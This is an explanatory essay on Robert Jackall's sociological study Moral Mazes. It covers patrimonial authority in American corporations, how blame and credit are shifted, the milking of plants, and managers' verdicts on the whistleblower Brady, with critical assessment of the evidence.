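# Robert Jackall's Moral Mazes: A Study of Corporate Managers and Its Findings

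## What did Jackall study, and how does authority work in the firms he describes?

*Moral Mazes: The World of Corporate Managers* is a book by the sociologist Robert Jackall about managers in large American companies. It examines how they see their work, why some of them rise, and what they come to treat as right at the office. Jackall did his fieldwork in the 1980s, mainly at a chemical company, a textile company and a public relations firm. Oxford University Press published the book in the spring of 1988.

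The mazes of the title are both the labyrinthine structures of big organisations and the moral quandaries that people meet inside them, as Jackall (2009) explained in *Moral Mazes Redux*. The question behind his research was "how does bureaucracy shape moral consciousness?" A bureaucracy here is an organisation that works through a hierarchy of offices, divided work and written rules. Jackall adds that it is always a system of power and privilege. To answer his question, he studied what he calls moral rules-in-use, the rules of conduct that managers actually follow at work, which may differ from those they profess in public or hold to at home.

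Managers suited the question because they make the rules and must also live under them. For that reason, Jackall called them the quintessential bureaucratic work group in an interview he and Laroche published in the *European Management Journal* in 2006. In *Moral Mazes* he goes further and describes them as the main carriers of a bureaucratic ethic. Unlike civil servants, who at least avow a code of public service, managers owe allegiance to the organisation, to the market, to whoever can command their loyalty, and to their own careers. Jackall also thought that academics, doctors, scientists and politicians would recognise the managers' dilemmas, so that a study of managers would show how bureaucracy shapes morality in society generally. This claim is better read as his reason for choosing the subject than as something fieldwork in a handful of companies could establish.

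Jackall, a longtime professor at Williams College in Massachusetts, had already written *Workers in a Labyrinth* (1978), a study of bank employees. He first set out his argument about managers in "Moral Mazes: Bureaucracy and Managerial Work", a 1983 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, which managers read. The article won the magazine's McKinsey Award, and the book followed five years later.

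### Three ideas from Max Weber

Much of Jackall's vocabulary comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), and the argument is hard to follow without three of Weber's ideas.

The first is bureaucracy in its pure form. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, summarise it as a hierarchical, professional and disciplined staff that follows rules, acts impersonally and advances on merit. Weber meant this as an "ideal type", a simplified model to compare real organisations with. In practice, according to *In Praise of Bureaucracy*, the rules apply to everybody, with no special treatment for a friend, a relative or an important person.

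Under patrimonial authority, by contrast, a ruler governs through people attached to him personally, such as trusted companions and court servants. Weber's *Bureaucracy* (2019 edition) treats this as the historical norm and permanent offices with fixed jurisdictions as the exception. He thought bureaucracy developed fully only in the modern state and in the most advanced capitalist businesses. A large American corporation is therefore one of the last places a reader of Weber would expect to find patrimonial authority.

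Jackall compares the modern corporation with an earlier Protestant ethic, which he describes as the outlook of an independent, property-owning middle class. Its members saved and reinvested, kept their word, and believed that hard work would be rewarded in this life as a sign of God's favour in the next. In the corporation, he argues, that sign comes from bosses and the market instead, which leaves managers in "a Calvinist world without a Calvinist God", as anxious as the old believers but without their assurance that effort counts.

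### The fieldwork and the struggle to get in

All the company names in the book are pseudonyms. Covenant Corporation is a conglomerate, and Alchemy Inc. is its chemical company. Weft Corporation makes textiles, and Images Inc. is a public relations firm. Jackall also gathered material at 36 other corporations that eventually refused him full access, and he wrote detailed case studies of 18 whistleblowers in 13 large organisations, some of them government bodies. He asked corporate managers to judge the case of one of these whistleblowers, an accountant named Brady.

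Jackall mostly studied upper-middle-level managers. Martin (1997), in *Corporate culture*, likens him to an anthropologist with an unfamiliar tribe because he spent many months interviewing managers, watching them in action and reading their documents. Accounts differ on whether the project took about four years or eight, perhaps only because some include the time between the first article and the finished book.

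Jackall was slow to gain access to companies, and he treats the attempt as part of his evidence. Most of the companies that turned him down gave practical reasons, saying that a study of managerial ethics would bring them no tangible benefit or that the timing was bad because they were going through "transitions". Some managers liked the project but advised him to present it as a technical problem, such as executive succession in multinationals, to remove every mention of ethics and values, and to write about decision-making and "trade-offs". He did this in draft after draft, and some managers then dismissed the result as reinventing the wheel.

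The bland version also lost Jackall support among academics. A prominent ethicist who had offered to help was "uncomfortable" with it because it no longer disclosed what the study was about. Jackall agreed to go back to the franker proposal, and the ethicist introduced him to a high-ranking executive. The executive was reluctant to ask his colleagues to let an outsider, untested in the corporate world, examine their ethics.

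Jackall gained access to Weft, the textile company, through a personal recommendation. An executive guided him through several more rewrites of his proposal, which recast the moral issues of managerial work as issues of public relations, and then vouched for him to a well-placed man at the company. As far as Jackall knows, nobody else ever saw the proposal. In his account, the two were satisfied that he could be "flexible" and that he understood what managers care about most in managerial ethics, which is how it looks to the public.

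Jackall later concluded from the refusals that corporate hierarchies are nearly always in political upheaval, which makes an inquisitive outsider a hazard. He also saw that managers can approve only the kind of study they could defend in the language their colleagues already use. They had judged him exactly as they judge one another, by whether they could feel comfortable with him.

It is hard to tell whether the 36 refusals reflected the companies' internal politics, because a company with no use for a study of ethics would probably have declined anyway. The rewriting is stronger evidence, because managers told Jackall which words to remove. How he gained access also affects what the book can claim, since he studied firms he got into through chance and personal connections.

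### Promises up the line, loyalty to the boss

Jackall reports in *Moral Mazes* that when managers in these companies describe their work to an outsider, they almost always say whom they work for before they say what they do. For example, they say that they work for Bill James or that they are in Joe Bell's group.

The reporting system underlies this habit. Each manager collects profit targets or other objectives from his subordinates and uses them to decide what he can promise his own boss. The boss combines that promise with those of his other subordinates and makes a promise to the person above him, and so on up to the chief executive officer (CEO). Business people call this method management by objectives. Pressure moves down the same chain, as the CEO pushes for his own goals and superiors at each level push for higher figures. Bosses and subordinates haggle over numbers that will look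 respectable but still be within reach. Managers call these negotiations "conspiracies".

An invented example shows why such a system becomes personal. Three product managers each promise their boss $10 million in profit, and he promises the division president $30 million. A year later, one of the three brings in only $6 million. The boss is now $4 million short on a personal commitment, and he can do little to make up the difference because he runs no product himself. His ability to keep his promise depended on the three managers having told him honestly what they could deliver.

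Jackall calls what a subordinate owes his boss fealty, a term from feudal Europe for the loyalty a vassal swore to a lord. A subordinate must not overcommit his boss, and must keep him from making mistakes, especially public ones. He must keep his boss informed so that he isn't caught unprepared in front of others. He must never go around his boss to someone higher or contradict him in public. First names and easy manners are the norm in American offices, but the subordinate still follows the boss's lead in conversation, laughs at his jokes, and holds back any of his own that might outshine them. Managers told Jackall that a subordinate should also stay at least three drinks behind his boss at social functions.

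Subordinates have these duties even to a bad boss. A subordinate who gives in to the temptation to let a mistake-prone boss make a fool of himself may damage his own career too. Worse, other managers will distrust anyone who withheld crucial information from his boss, even if they agree that the boss is incompetent.

In return for all this, the boss grants subordinates small favours, such as moving a wall panel to enlarge an office and perhaps adding a couch. Subordinates may also rise when the boss does. The most valuable benefit is protection when things go wrong. Other managers see a boss who cannot or will not shield his people as weak or untrustworthy. This protection has a limit that nobody defines. A subordinate may lose it by making a mistake that others consider dumb, and will almost certainly lose it by going over the boss's head.

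### Patrons

A junior manager may also have a patron, a powerful senior manager who promotes and protects him in return for loyalty and information. The patron may be his direct boss or someone several levels higher. If the patron is higher up, the junior manager still owes his immediate boss everything described above, but he also owes the patron a vaguer loyalty.

Patrons matter because competence stops deciding who gets promoted above a certain level. Managers at Alchemy put that level at grade 13 out of 25, which took in the top 8.5 per cent of management. Past that grade, they took competence for granted and assumed that everyone had about the same amount. According to one manager, people see in others what they like, and a superior who has once judged another man's protégé less able than his own will keep seeing him that way and choose his own man whenever a post opens. A patron can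 also shield a rising star from criticism.

A tie to a powerful executive can begin by accident. Jackall retells a story about a young manager who went jogging at 5:30 one morning during a company conference and met a powerful vice-president doing the same. The vice-president now praises his work and introduces him to other influential executives. Jackall heard the story as corporate folklore about luck, so it is better evidence of what managers believe about promotion than of how often promotion happens that way.

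Clients, in turn, agree with their patron. Jackall found that patrons and clique leaders valued almost nothing more highly than the appearance of unanimity among their followers, especially during turmoil.

### A bureaucracy that runs like a court

Jackall calls the whole arrangement patrimonial bureaucracy, which he defined in his interview with Laroche as "a hierarchical structure permeated by close personal ties". *Prussia meets Versailles* (2022), a software engineer's review on the blog Surfing Complexity, compares the chart of offices and the rulebook to the Prussian state, and the jockeying for favour to the court of Louis XIV.

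The firms combine formal bureaucracy with personal rule. They have numbered grades, budgets, reporting lines and formal procedures, which managers cannot simply ignore. But managers often make decisions outside these formal systems. One upper-middle manager at Alchemy described a huge computerised inventory of skills, which employees updated every year. He said that it did not amount to much, and that the real choices about jobs came from "a bunch of guys sitting informally in a room". This counts against the expectation that personal rule fades as an organisation becomes more modern, though it does not refute Weber, whose pure type of bureaucracy was never a description of any actual office.

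The CEO has particular influence because he is at the top of the chain of promises. Every commitment in the company ultimately adds up to one made to him, and he decides whether the people below have kept it. Managers therefore spend a good deal of time guessing at his moods. A few years before Jackall's account, Weft's new CEO expressed mild concern about the running costs of the company's rented cars. By the next day, without any order, a strict system for monitoring mileage had replaced the old casual one.

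Covenant's official policy was to let its companies govern themselves. Jackall argues that this in fact concentrated power at the top, because managers who feared for their careers would not act without the CEO's approval. A top Alchemy official told him that when the CEO said to manage for cash, they managed for cash. The CEO could also act on personal taste. He sold large tracts of mineral land at strikingly low prices. The stated reason was that Covenant lacked the experience to mine efficiently, as the business's low profits showed. A manager close to the matter thought the CEO simply felt uneasy with mining and had ignored the fact that the company was still selling its minerals at prices negotiated forty years earlier. This was a guess about the CEO's motives, but Jackall found it likely. He reports that many managers expect this kind of executive fiat to overturn any orderly processes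 they set up.

### Covenant and Alchemy, 1979 to 1981

All these elements come together in the story of Alchemy under a president whom Jackall calls Smith.

Covenant got a new CEO in 1979, and he soon reorganised the whole business. Jackall says most new CEOs do something similar. In his reading, a shake-up keeps the newcomer from inheriting blame for old mistakes, impresses Wall Street, and puts into power people whose first loyalty is to him. The official reason was that a major consulting firm had considered every option. The CEO divided the corporation into five companies, Alchemy, Energy, Metals, Electronics and Instruments, and chose each president himself. He then told the presidents to reorganise their own companies and fire as many people as possible, which was called "census reduction". The presidents supposedly had a free hand, but in retrospect he seemed to have insisted on certain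 senior appointments.

Smith had come up through marketing in a small but important speciality. Soon his former associates held virtually every important position in the chemical company. The managers Jackall spoke to accepted this as a fact of life and said Smith had picked the people he was comfortable with. In the 2006 interview, Jackall described the same pattern across all his main field sites. Managers who had come up together through one division formed a cohort, and when one of them won power, he appointed colleagues from it. Members of other cohorts were expendable. At Alchemy, a different CEO or president would have promoted different people and dropped many of those who now did well.

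The first year, 1980, went very well. Alchemy met its financial commitments to the CEO, so Smith kept his autonomy, and he used it to weed out or undercut more managers he felt uneasy with. Profits were high, and managers expected deregulation and a boom under Ronald Reagan. On the day after Reagan's election, they danced in the corridors.

The presidency of Covenant was open, and the heads of all five companies wanted it. Smith, eager to impress, committed Alchemy to an overambitious target for 1981 just as the economy slid into recession. By the middle of the year the company had to lower its targets. Upper-middle managers had to squeeze more profit out of the people below them while appearing cheerful. One top executive explained that the new CEO took everyone from the old regime for a dummy, so past successes counted for nothing and managers had to win at least three times out of four.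 Towards the end of the year it became clear that Alchemy would reach only 60 per cent of its profit target, even with some remarkable bookkeeping.

Rumours spread that Smith was finished and would take the whole structure down with him, or that the CEO meant to sell the company. The CEO had reportedly forbidden the fertiliser managers ever again to blame poor sales on the weather or on bankrupt farmers. One of his trusted troubleshooters publicly accused people of disloyalty to Covenant for missing a nine o'clock staff meeting during one of the worst snowstorms in twenty years.

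Smith kept his job through the year. He shifted the blame onto a few general managers, all from the old process division, and fired them. But he lost administrative control of the corporate headquarters site. Managers read this as a bad sign because in corporate politics one never gives up an asset, even a troublesome one.

Jackall concludes that management takes care of itself, or at least of the managers it knows. The outcome fits his account well, since the man who made the excessive promise kept his job while people from another part of the company lost theirs. But the process division may have had the worst results in a recession, and a president with no favourites might also have cut there first. Smith's appointments in 1979 are firmer evidence of patrimonial rule. He filled almost every important post with former associates before any of them had produced results under him, and managers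 who watched him do it said he chose people he felt comfortable with.

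## How are credit and blame assigned, and why can managers outrun their mistakes?

Smith survived Alchemy's bad year because he could blame other people. Jackall thinks superiors in all these firms had some of the same power, because they left details to their subordinates and took the credit themselves. He uses this habit to explain why managers put off decisions, let plants run down and leave the consequences to their successors.

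### Details down, credit up

Bosses in these companies prefer to state an objective and leave the method to someone else. Officially, they do this to give subordinates autonomy. Jackall thinks they also want to avoid tedious work, and that delegating protects them in two ways.

First, a boss who states only the goal keeps his right to criticise. A high-level executive at Alchemy explained that telling a man to do A, B and C implies that they will work. If they don't, the executive is partly responsible for the failure and can't bawl the man out.

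The boss also avoids what Jackall calls guilty knowledge. He asks a subordinate for his best thinking on a problem, listens to the report, and says he thinks the man can do better. They repeat this until the subordinate works out every detail of the solution the boss wanted from the start. The boss never has to hear what carrying it out will involve. Some orders from the top are more direct, such as an instruction to sell a certain plant and report back once there is a deal.

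Executives who keep their distance from details come to expect success without complications and react badly to bad news. This gives middle managers, who do know the details, good reason to send only cheerful reports upward. They are also the obvious people to blame if a plan fails.

Credit usually goes to the highest-ranking person involved. Research directors build reputations on the work of junior researchers, and committee chairmen adopt members' suggestions as their own, sometimes in front of the people who made them. Subordinates have to take this with good humor. The boss then hands out some of the credit as he judges prudent, occasionally to people who had nothing to do with the project. A middle manager can therefore only accept credit as a gift, even when he has earned it, and accepting it reaffirms his fealty to the boss.

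### Why good results do not settle promotion

Above grade 13 at Alchemy, where everyone took competence for granted, a manager still had to hit his numbers, which means meeting the profit or output target he had promised his boss. Jackall gives three rules for how much this counted:

- A manager responsible for profit who regularly misses his numbers will not survive.
- A manager who always hits them but lacks the required social skills will not rise.
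- A manager who sometimes misses them but has all the right social traits will rise.

A general manager at Alchemy also said that "you can lose money and still be an insider", and that making money doesn't guarantee a manager insider status. Jackall reports that profits above forecast hurt a manager's long-run credibility as much as profits below it. A staff official at Covenant explained that the company relies on these forecasts when it withholds money from one business to fund another, so results far from forecast in either direction make the choice look arbitrary.

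The social skills include an ability to present well. An Alchemy executive had seen many men promoted beyond their abilities after one good presentation to senior management. A superior can also damage a career with a remark. One executive said that to finish somebody off, you say that he can't get along with people, which really means "that he pissed me off". The victim may never find out. These are managers' own accounts, and testing how closely the three rules hold would require comparing promotion records with profit figures.

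Many managers attributed the rest to luck. A product manager said that one man can try hard and meet disaster while another does nothing and watches his business boom. A top executive at Weft said there were no marketing geniuses, only great markets. Managers also told a story about a plant manager whose machinery had stopped. His technicians were baffled and everyone was looking at him, so he ordered them to dump ten pounds of phosphate into the machine, though he had no idea whether it would help. The machine started and he became a hero.

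Others disagreed. An executive vice-president at Weft said that the people who get ahead come in early, leave late and don't go on coffee breaks. Sales managers and plant managers, whose output can be counted in sales, tons of soda ash or yards of cloth, often thought so too. Managers seem to believe in merit where output can be measured, and to lose that belief where superiors have to interpret it. Both beliefs can be self-serving. Jackall notes that talk of hard work justifies the rise of those who have already risen, and talk of luck would console anyone passed over. But successful managers also told him about luck, and they had little to gain by saying it.

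### Looking up and looking around

A manager has good reason to fear making decisions, because his standing depends on how others interpret results he barely controls. He copes by looking up and looking around for cues from superiors and peers before he commits himself.

One manager illustrated this with a story about a set of product designs. An independent designer had shown them to the company's president, and the manager was then called to a room where about nine colleagues stood around a table covered with the designs. He hated them on sight. Somebody asked his opinion, but before he could answer, people were jumping up and down and clapping the designer on the back. They had already decided to go ahead because the president had loved the collection. It failed completely. The manager told the story after the failure, so he may remember his doubts as firmer than they were. But he doesn't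 claim to have objected, though that would have made him look better.

Another manager said that the company's training courses on decision-making had nothing to do with how people there actually decided. He said the two guiding principles were to avoid making any decision if you can and, if you must make one, to involve as many people as possible, so that "you're able to point in as many directions as possible" if it goes wrong.

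Dividing up the work also makes managers more cautious. In principle, they learn the details of decisions elsewhere in the business only if they need them for their own work, so few people see a whole problem. A manager facing a hard choice involves colleagues partly so that they can't as easily deny later that they knew, but they often manage to forget anyway. Senior managers generally decide more readily because they can set the standards for judging their choices, though Jackall saw the same paralysis in them when they sensed trouble.

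### The coke battery

Jackall's best-known example of a delayed decision concerns a coke battery, a bank of ovens that bakes coal into coke for making steel. The chemical company's large, old battery was failing, and fixing it early would have cost about $6 million. The managers kept postponing the investment and patched the battery instead, until it collapsed in 1979.

After that they had little left to decide. The company had legal obligations, and it could either repair the battery as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded or shut the plant and lose several hundred million dollars. The reviewer at Surfing Complexity puts the eventual cost at more than $100 million in 1979 dollars, including EPA violations and lawsuits.

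On these figures, the company should have paid for the early repair if the chance of a collapse was higher than about 6 per cent. But the repair would have taken $6 million off the profit of the department whose manager had to decide, and he would have looked much less efficient than the manager of the plant next door when the next promotion came up. If the repair prevented a collapse, he would get no credit for it. If he patched the battery and moved to another job before it collapsed, someone else would have to deal with the collapse.

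He would also have had to defend the repair while the battery was still running. A manager told Jackall that deciding before one has to "risks political catastrophe", because people can always call the decision unwise even if it seems correct on other grounds. Once the battery had collapsed, everyone could agree on what to do because they could say there was no choice. Managers say that in such cases the decision made itself.

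So each manager could rationally delay while the company's risk grew. The case is less useful for judging how often this happens or how much it usually costs, because engineers patch plenty of old equipment that then runs for years, and people don't tell stories about it.

### How the blame finds somebody

In Jackall's account, blame has little to do with the merits of a case. A manager is to blame once others publicly associate him with a failure and someone in authority endorses that association or at least lets it stand. Blame tends to fall on whoever is politically weak or expendable at the time.

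Jackall gives the example of a long-term contract that Covenant signed some years before the energy crisis to supply natural gas to a buyer he calls Jones. The deal was sensible at the time, but then gas prices soared, and Covenant still had to deliver at 20 cents a unit when the market price was $2.

The new CEO wanted this burden out of his capital accounts and told a subordinate to get rid of it. The subordinate sold the gas storage operation to another party, Grey, who took over the obligation to Jones. In return, Covenant agreed to buy gas from Grey for some of its plants at grossly inflated prices. The deal moved the loss from the capital accounts, which the CEO wanted to show to Wall Street, into the plants' running costs.

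A new vice-president several levels down in the chemical company took over those plants in a reorganisation. The gas bills reduced his division's earnings, which weakened his position. He eventually resigned to "pursue new opportunities".

The origin of this loss was known. There were contracts with Jones and with Grey, and somebody knew the history well enough for Jackall to learn it. Knowing the origin made no difference, because the vice-president's division was losing money and that was what counted.

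Managers try to protect themselves from blame. They write memos to put their views on record, and they write so many that colleagues judge how dangerous an issue is by how much paper it produces. But they rely more on allies than on memos. One manager warned that "you only get to explain things away once" and that a man the others have never liked won't get even that chance.

### Milking a plant and leaving in time

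The coke battery managers had to worry about this year's profit because their bosses did. An upper-middle manager at Alchemy remembered that when he ran a plant, his boss phoned every three hours to ask how many tons of soda ash it had made since the last call. "Our horizon is today's lunch," another manager said.

This pressure can lead to waste. One Covenant plant produced a useful by-product at no extra cost and only had to store it until another operation needed it. Covenant's accounting rules treated the by-product as inventory, which counted against managers at the end of the financial year, so the managers threw it out. Two months later a shortage tripled the price, and they had to buy the same material from competitors.

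Covenant and Weft both put great weight on return on assets (profit divided by the value of the assets) and based bonuses on it. A manager can raise this figure by earning more or by letting the assets shrink. For example, a plant that earns $10 million a year on assets of $100 million has a return of 10 per cent. If the manager skips $2 million of maintenance and puts off replacing worn machines, so that the assets fall to $90 million, the same sales produce a profit of $12 million and a return of 13.3 per cent. His performance appears to have improved, although the plant is in worse condition.

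Managers call this starving a plant if it is brief and milking it if it lasts longer. One manager's favourite methods were letting the stock of spare parts run down, leaving retired workers' jobs empty, cutting overtime, and lowering quality standards, which customers will accept for a while. If the neglect goes too far, the plant breaks down while the manager is still there.

The most notorious milker in the book is a manager Jackall calls Noll, who was said to have milked every plant he had ever supervised. According to one story, a vice-president, then his superior, accused him of it in a public meeting. Noll asked the vice-president how he thought he had got to where he was and how he thought he stayed there.

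An upper-middle manager blamed Noll for the failure of an expensive new programme at a plant in Ohio. He thought Noll had let the plant run down so far that nothing put into it would have worked. The manager did not object to milking a plant, provided the person doing it gets out in time. The successor then has to spend heavily to put things right, and people tell him that old Noll ran the place well without all that money. But the manager said that one must not spend millions on new equipment for a plant one is milking.

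A passage in *Moral Mazes* about a failed production process may describe the same episode. The company lost about $50 million, and a "circle of blame" formed. The researchers had made the process work on an experimental scale and blamed the engineers for how they implemented it, while the engineers blamed the research. A costly new process that fails in a real plant fits the Ohio story well. But the passage names neither Noll nor Ohio, so the match is only a likely inference, and the $50 million loss can't be firmly attributed to Noll. Even if the two cases are the same, the milking theory is one manager's explanation alongside two others.

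Managers speak of outrunning their mistakes, which means leaving a job before the problems they caused are traced to them. A company lawyer gave an example from his own work. He could draft a contract with a phrase that would badly harm the company in certain circumstances. If those circumstances arose after he had changed jobs, nobody would connect the phrase to him, and whoever held the post by then would be stuck with the problem. He thought people in high positions had never stayed anywhere long enough for their problems to catch up with them. Jackall records similar reasoning about pollution cases, which typically took fifteen years to reach court, by which time the executives responsible would have moved on.

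Managers in these firms could change jobs fast enough to leave their mistakes behind. One manager at Weft, after two years of training and a short spell as a supervisor, held three posts of six months each. He then spent four years as assistant manager of one mill, two years in the same job at a larger one, and two years running a mill, before the company put him in charge of a group of mills. A machine that takes five years to wear out would have outlasted each of these postings. But quick promotion doesn't prove that a manager is escaping his mistakes, because companies also move their best people quickly.

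Jackall contrasts the managers who outrun their mistakes with one he calls Young, who tried to prepare his business for the future while still meeting the demand for immediate profit. Young stayed, and his mistakes caught up with him. The luckiest managers gain the power to fire their successors for mistakes that they, not the successors, made. Jackall says executives at the very top brazen out their mistakes more than they outrun them. He calls this arrangement organized irresponsibility, a phrase he takes from the sociologist C. Wright Mills.

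### Would a record of decisions change this?

Jackall thinks missing records are a large part of why managers can outrun their mistakes. In an interview (Laroche and Jackall, 2006), he said that big corporations have no tracking system for credit or blame, "none whatsoever", and that managers who face short-term pressure without measurable accountability might as well "take the money and run". In 2009, he made the milder claim that few bureaucracies have formal systems for allotting blame. The milder claim is more plausible, because some mistakes do catch up with people. Managers in his own book remember one another's careers in great detail, including public embarrassments, and he says that even a coincidental link with a disaster can haunt someone years later.

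Much of what Jackall describes would continue even if records were perfect. Bosses take credit for ideas in front of the people who had them. The gas contracts existed on paper but did not protect the vice-president. Noll's colleagues knew what he did to plants, and his retort suggests that his superior had profited from it. In these cases somebody knew the facts, but those with authority had no reason to act on them.

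Missing records matter more for the lawyer. If the company could trace a bad clause to the man who drafted it, changing jobs would not protect him. They also matter more for a boss who steers a subordinate towards a solution without stating it, since he can deny his part only if there is no record of the conversation.

A record of who approved what could even make managers more timid, because they already avoid decisions for fear that others will connect them with a failure. At the coke plant, it might have listed anyone who spent $6 million on a repair, but no one as responsible for the years of patching. To help, it would have to list putting off a repair as a decision and show who made it.

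Longer postings would work more directly, because a manager who milked a plant would still be running it when it wore out. A company could also inspect each plant when its manager leaves and deduct the neglected maintenance from his results, or hold back part of his bonus for some years. All of these depend on superiors who are willing to look for the damage, and they face the same yearly targets and may expect to move on themselves.

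Jackall found something like a working check on the shop floor at Weft. Weavers earned piece rates, so they tended to restart a faulty loom any way they could and leave the proper repair to the next shift, which is milking on a small scale. But their supervisors answered for the efficiency of the whole plant, so they constantly counted loom stops, a simple measure, to make sure that bad looms got attention.

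The federal limit on cotton dust in textile mills had a similar effect from outside. Executives admitted privately that it had been the main force behind new technology in their industry and had made them think further ahead. Such a rule applies to whoever holds the post, so a manager can't gain on his rivals by leaving the expense to a successor. But the executives also said privately that they would not have spent the money if the new machinery had not raised productivity.

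## What counts as right and wrong for a manager at work?

Jackall's central claim is that managers follow moral rules-in-use at work and set aside the morality they hold elsewhere. The manager who blamed Noll for the failure in Ohio was applying one such rule. He accepted milking a plant but objected to buying expensive machinery for it while doing so. A former vice-president quoted in *Moral Mazes* said that the standards a man keeps at home and at church don't settle what is right at work, which is simply "what the guy above you wants from you".

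Managers seldom state these rules, so they have to learn them by watching other people. Jackall found that they hardly discuss ethics with one another except at occasional, strained seminars run by ethicists, where senior people solemnly recite conventional principles. The rules vary with a manager's rank, how close he is to the market, and whether he is responsible for profits or only advises those who are.

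According to Jackall, a bureaucracy lets people keep whatever private beliefs and motives they like as long as they follow its rules in public. He asks how they learn to leave those beliefs out of their decisions.

### Making other people comfortable

Managers say they "feel comfortable" with a colleague they trust, which Jackall takes to be an intuitive judgement that the colleague is reliable and predictable. Predictability matters because no one's position is safe for long, and a manager in trouble needs to know how the people around him will behave. Managers are therefore always on probation with one another, and Jackall thinks the resulting anxiety may be the key experience of their work.

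Managers pass the test by being team players, which partly means working long hours. When Covenant's new CEO reached headquarters at 6:30 one morning and found nobody there, he left notes on his top executives' desks telling them to call him when they got in, which added several hours to everyone's day. A team player is also cheerful, hides his ambition and never seems brilliant, because colleagues see brilliance as a threat. Women had less room to get this right, because male colleagues dismissed a warm woman as a lightweight and called a severe, ambitious one calculating.

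A team player must also be interchangeable with other managers of his rank, which leaves little room for scruples. Jackall says most companies would excuse a manager who did not want to work on weapons or on chemicals for nuclear power, but that stating the objection publicly would end his hopes of a high post. An Alchemy manager said colleagues would always wonder about such a man and expect him to object to the soda ash division next, because he didn't like glass. Another said that people can have any beliefs they want "as long as they leave them at home". But when one manager's wife lobbied for laws on chemical waste, a colleague asked how he could manage other people if he couldn't manage her.

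Bosses also use the language of team play to silence people. A middle-level manager at Alchemy said that someone who talks about team play is "out to squash dissent". Jackall adds that some groups of colleagues argue frankly, and that a subordinate can usually correct a factual error if he is tactful. The subordinate runs into trouble when the dispute is about judgement or what a superior wants.

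Ambitious managers go further and remake themselves. Jackall calls this self-rationalization, a term he takes from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. In the interview with Laroche and Jackall, he explained it as "self-streamlining", in which a person works out what the organisation rewards, then moulds his manner and the attitudes he displays to fit. One young manager at Alchemy had studied the men who did well after the 1979 reorganisation. They had short hair, button-down collars and no moustaches, gave slick presentations, and sent memos to get their names known. He said that although he had no sales job, he sold himself to everybody every day. Jackall notes that this man was more self-conscious about the process than most.

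Jackall bases his moral argument on the claim that a manager who treats himself as an object to adjust, package and sell begins to look at other people and at problems in the same way. The manager asks what has to be done and which relationships are worth keeping, which Jackall calls being alert to expediency. Eventually, as Jackall put it in 2009, the moral rules-in-use become indistinguishable from the rules for succeeding and avoiding failure. He thinks managers still feel moral dilemmas to the extent that they have not turned themselves into objects.

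That last idea is hard to test, because any manager who is troubled by his conscience can be classed as incompletely trained. It is also unclear whether training causes the detachment. Jackall told Laroche that the people who persist in self-rationalization are generally used to guarding their emotions and shield themselves from others, so companies may be promoting people who were already detached. Interviews with managers who have already risen can't easily separate this from the effects of training. The difference matters because a company that only selects detached people could select others, while one that produces them would have to change how it treats everybody.

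Someone who brings an outside morality into the office makes his colleagues uneasy. A health professional Jackall calls White found hearing loss among many workers at his corporation's textile mills. He collected data and wrote a report. He saw the hearing loss as a clear moral issue because of his training and religious background, but he had no supporters higher up, and his recommendations threatened powerful interests. He made no progress and eventually left. Jackall thinks White's moral stance was part of the problem, because colleagues who accepted it would have been bound by it before they knew which position their superiors favored.

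### The accountant who would not drop it

Jackall's main example is Brady, an accountant who discovered irregular payments, doctored invoices, figures shifted around in the accounts, and a pension fund fraud. He wrote an anonymous memorandum and discussed the matter with a close friend, a fixer who had no defined post but had access to the company's highest circles. The friend took the memorandum to a meeting of top executives. Immediately afterwards, the company fired the friend, and armed guards escorted him from the building.

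Brady realised only then that the CEO himself was manipulating the numbers. The CEO had personally set up a dual reporting system. In Jackall's account, it was partly a spy network to warn him if anybody came close to discovering his slush fund, although it looked like a safeguard for financial honesty.

Brady was now suspected of writing the memorandum. He took all his evidence to the company's chief lawyer, who refused to get involved. As soon as Brady's boss returned from Europe, the company fired Brady and threw him and his belongings out of the building. The CEO later retired, passed his job to a loyal lieutenant, and kept an honorary position as head of internal audit.

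Jackall then described the case to managers at the corporations he was studying and recorded what they thought of it. In their view, Brady had broken five basic rules:

1. Never go around your boss.
2. Tell your boss what he wants to hear, even if he says he wants disagreement.
3. Drop a matter when your boss wants it dropped.
4. Anticipate your boss's wishes, so that he doesn't have to give orders.
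5. Cover up whatever your boss doesn't want reported, and keep quiet about it.

They also thought Brady had plenty of excuses for doing nothing. In their view, many other executives must have known about the pension fund, and it was those executives' responsibility. They thought that he could have resigned, that nothing he did would make a difference, and that even a fool should have known the CEO was unlikely to take the blame.

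The managers also did not think the offences were serious. *Moral Mazes* reports their view that some bribes make the world work, and that adjusting inventory values or hiding money until a convenient moment is part of managing a large company. Managers' careers there depend on how others interpret their results, so they arrange the results. In their view, the whole point of a corporation is to risk other people's money instead of one's own.

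The managers' last complaint was about Brady himself. They said he had applied his profession's code where it had no bearing. They thought it disingenuous of him to fear that keeping silent would draw him into the corruption, because nobody reaches his level without being tainted. In their view, he had also called everyone else's conduct into question by acting on his principles, and had damaged the trust that managers need to work together. They told Jackall that they would have got rid of him too, and that managers do not want evangelists working for them.

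### What the verdicts on Brady are evidence of

These answers are more candid than one would expect from people talking to an academic about ethics. A manager who wanted to look good would have praised Brady, or at least regretted what happened to him. But some of them may have been showing Jackall how tough they were, since managers respect hard-headedness more than idealism and he had got into these companies partly by seeming "flexible".

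It is also unclear how far the managers endorsed the five rules. Even someone who admired Brady could correctly say that he lost his job because "he went around his boss". Jackall reports that the managers did more than explain the dismissal, since they saw no moral issue in the case and would have dismissed Brady without qualms. But this is his summary of many conversations, and parts of it, such as the view that truth is "socially defined", sound more like a sociologist than a manager. Nor were the managers indifferent to morality, since they were judging Brady's character when they called him disingenuous and a danger to trust. They seem to have held a morality of loyalty and discretion, and Brady was in the wrong by its standards.

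The exercise is weaker as a forecast of what these managers would do, because they knew how the story ended and had nothing at stake. Someone who discovered a fraud in his own accounts might lose sleep over it, or quietly tell a friend, as Brady first did. Brady was also one of the whistleblowers Jackall sought out, so his case shows what can happen to a person who persists but not how often people do.

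A manager called Tucker provides better evidence about conduct. He saw himself as a bit of a maverick. As a plant manager in the Deep South about twenty years earlier, he had appointed a black man to supervise white women, and when the other foremen protested, he threw them out of his office. He believed that a person's word is an important measure of the person. Yet Tucker kept quiet about a production process that may have harmed workers before the company changed it. Nothing was in writing, and he was sure everyone involved would, if necessary, deny any knowledge and say the change was made only for production reasons. He told Jackall that nobody wants to hurt people, but when such things happen, "you cover for yourself and your company".

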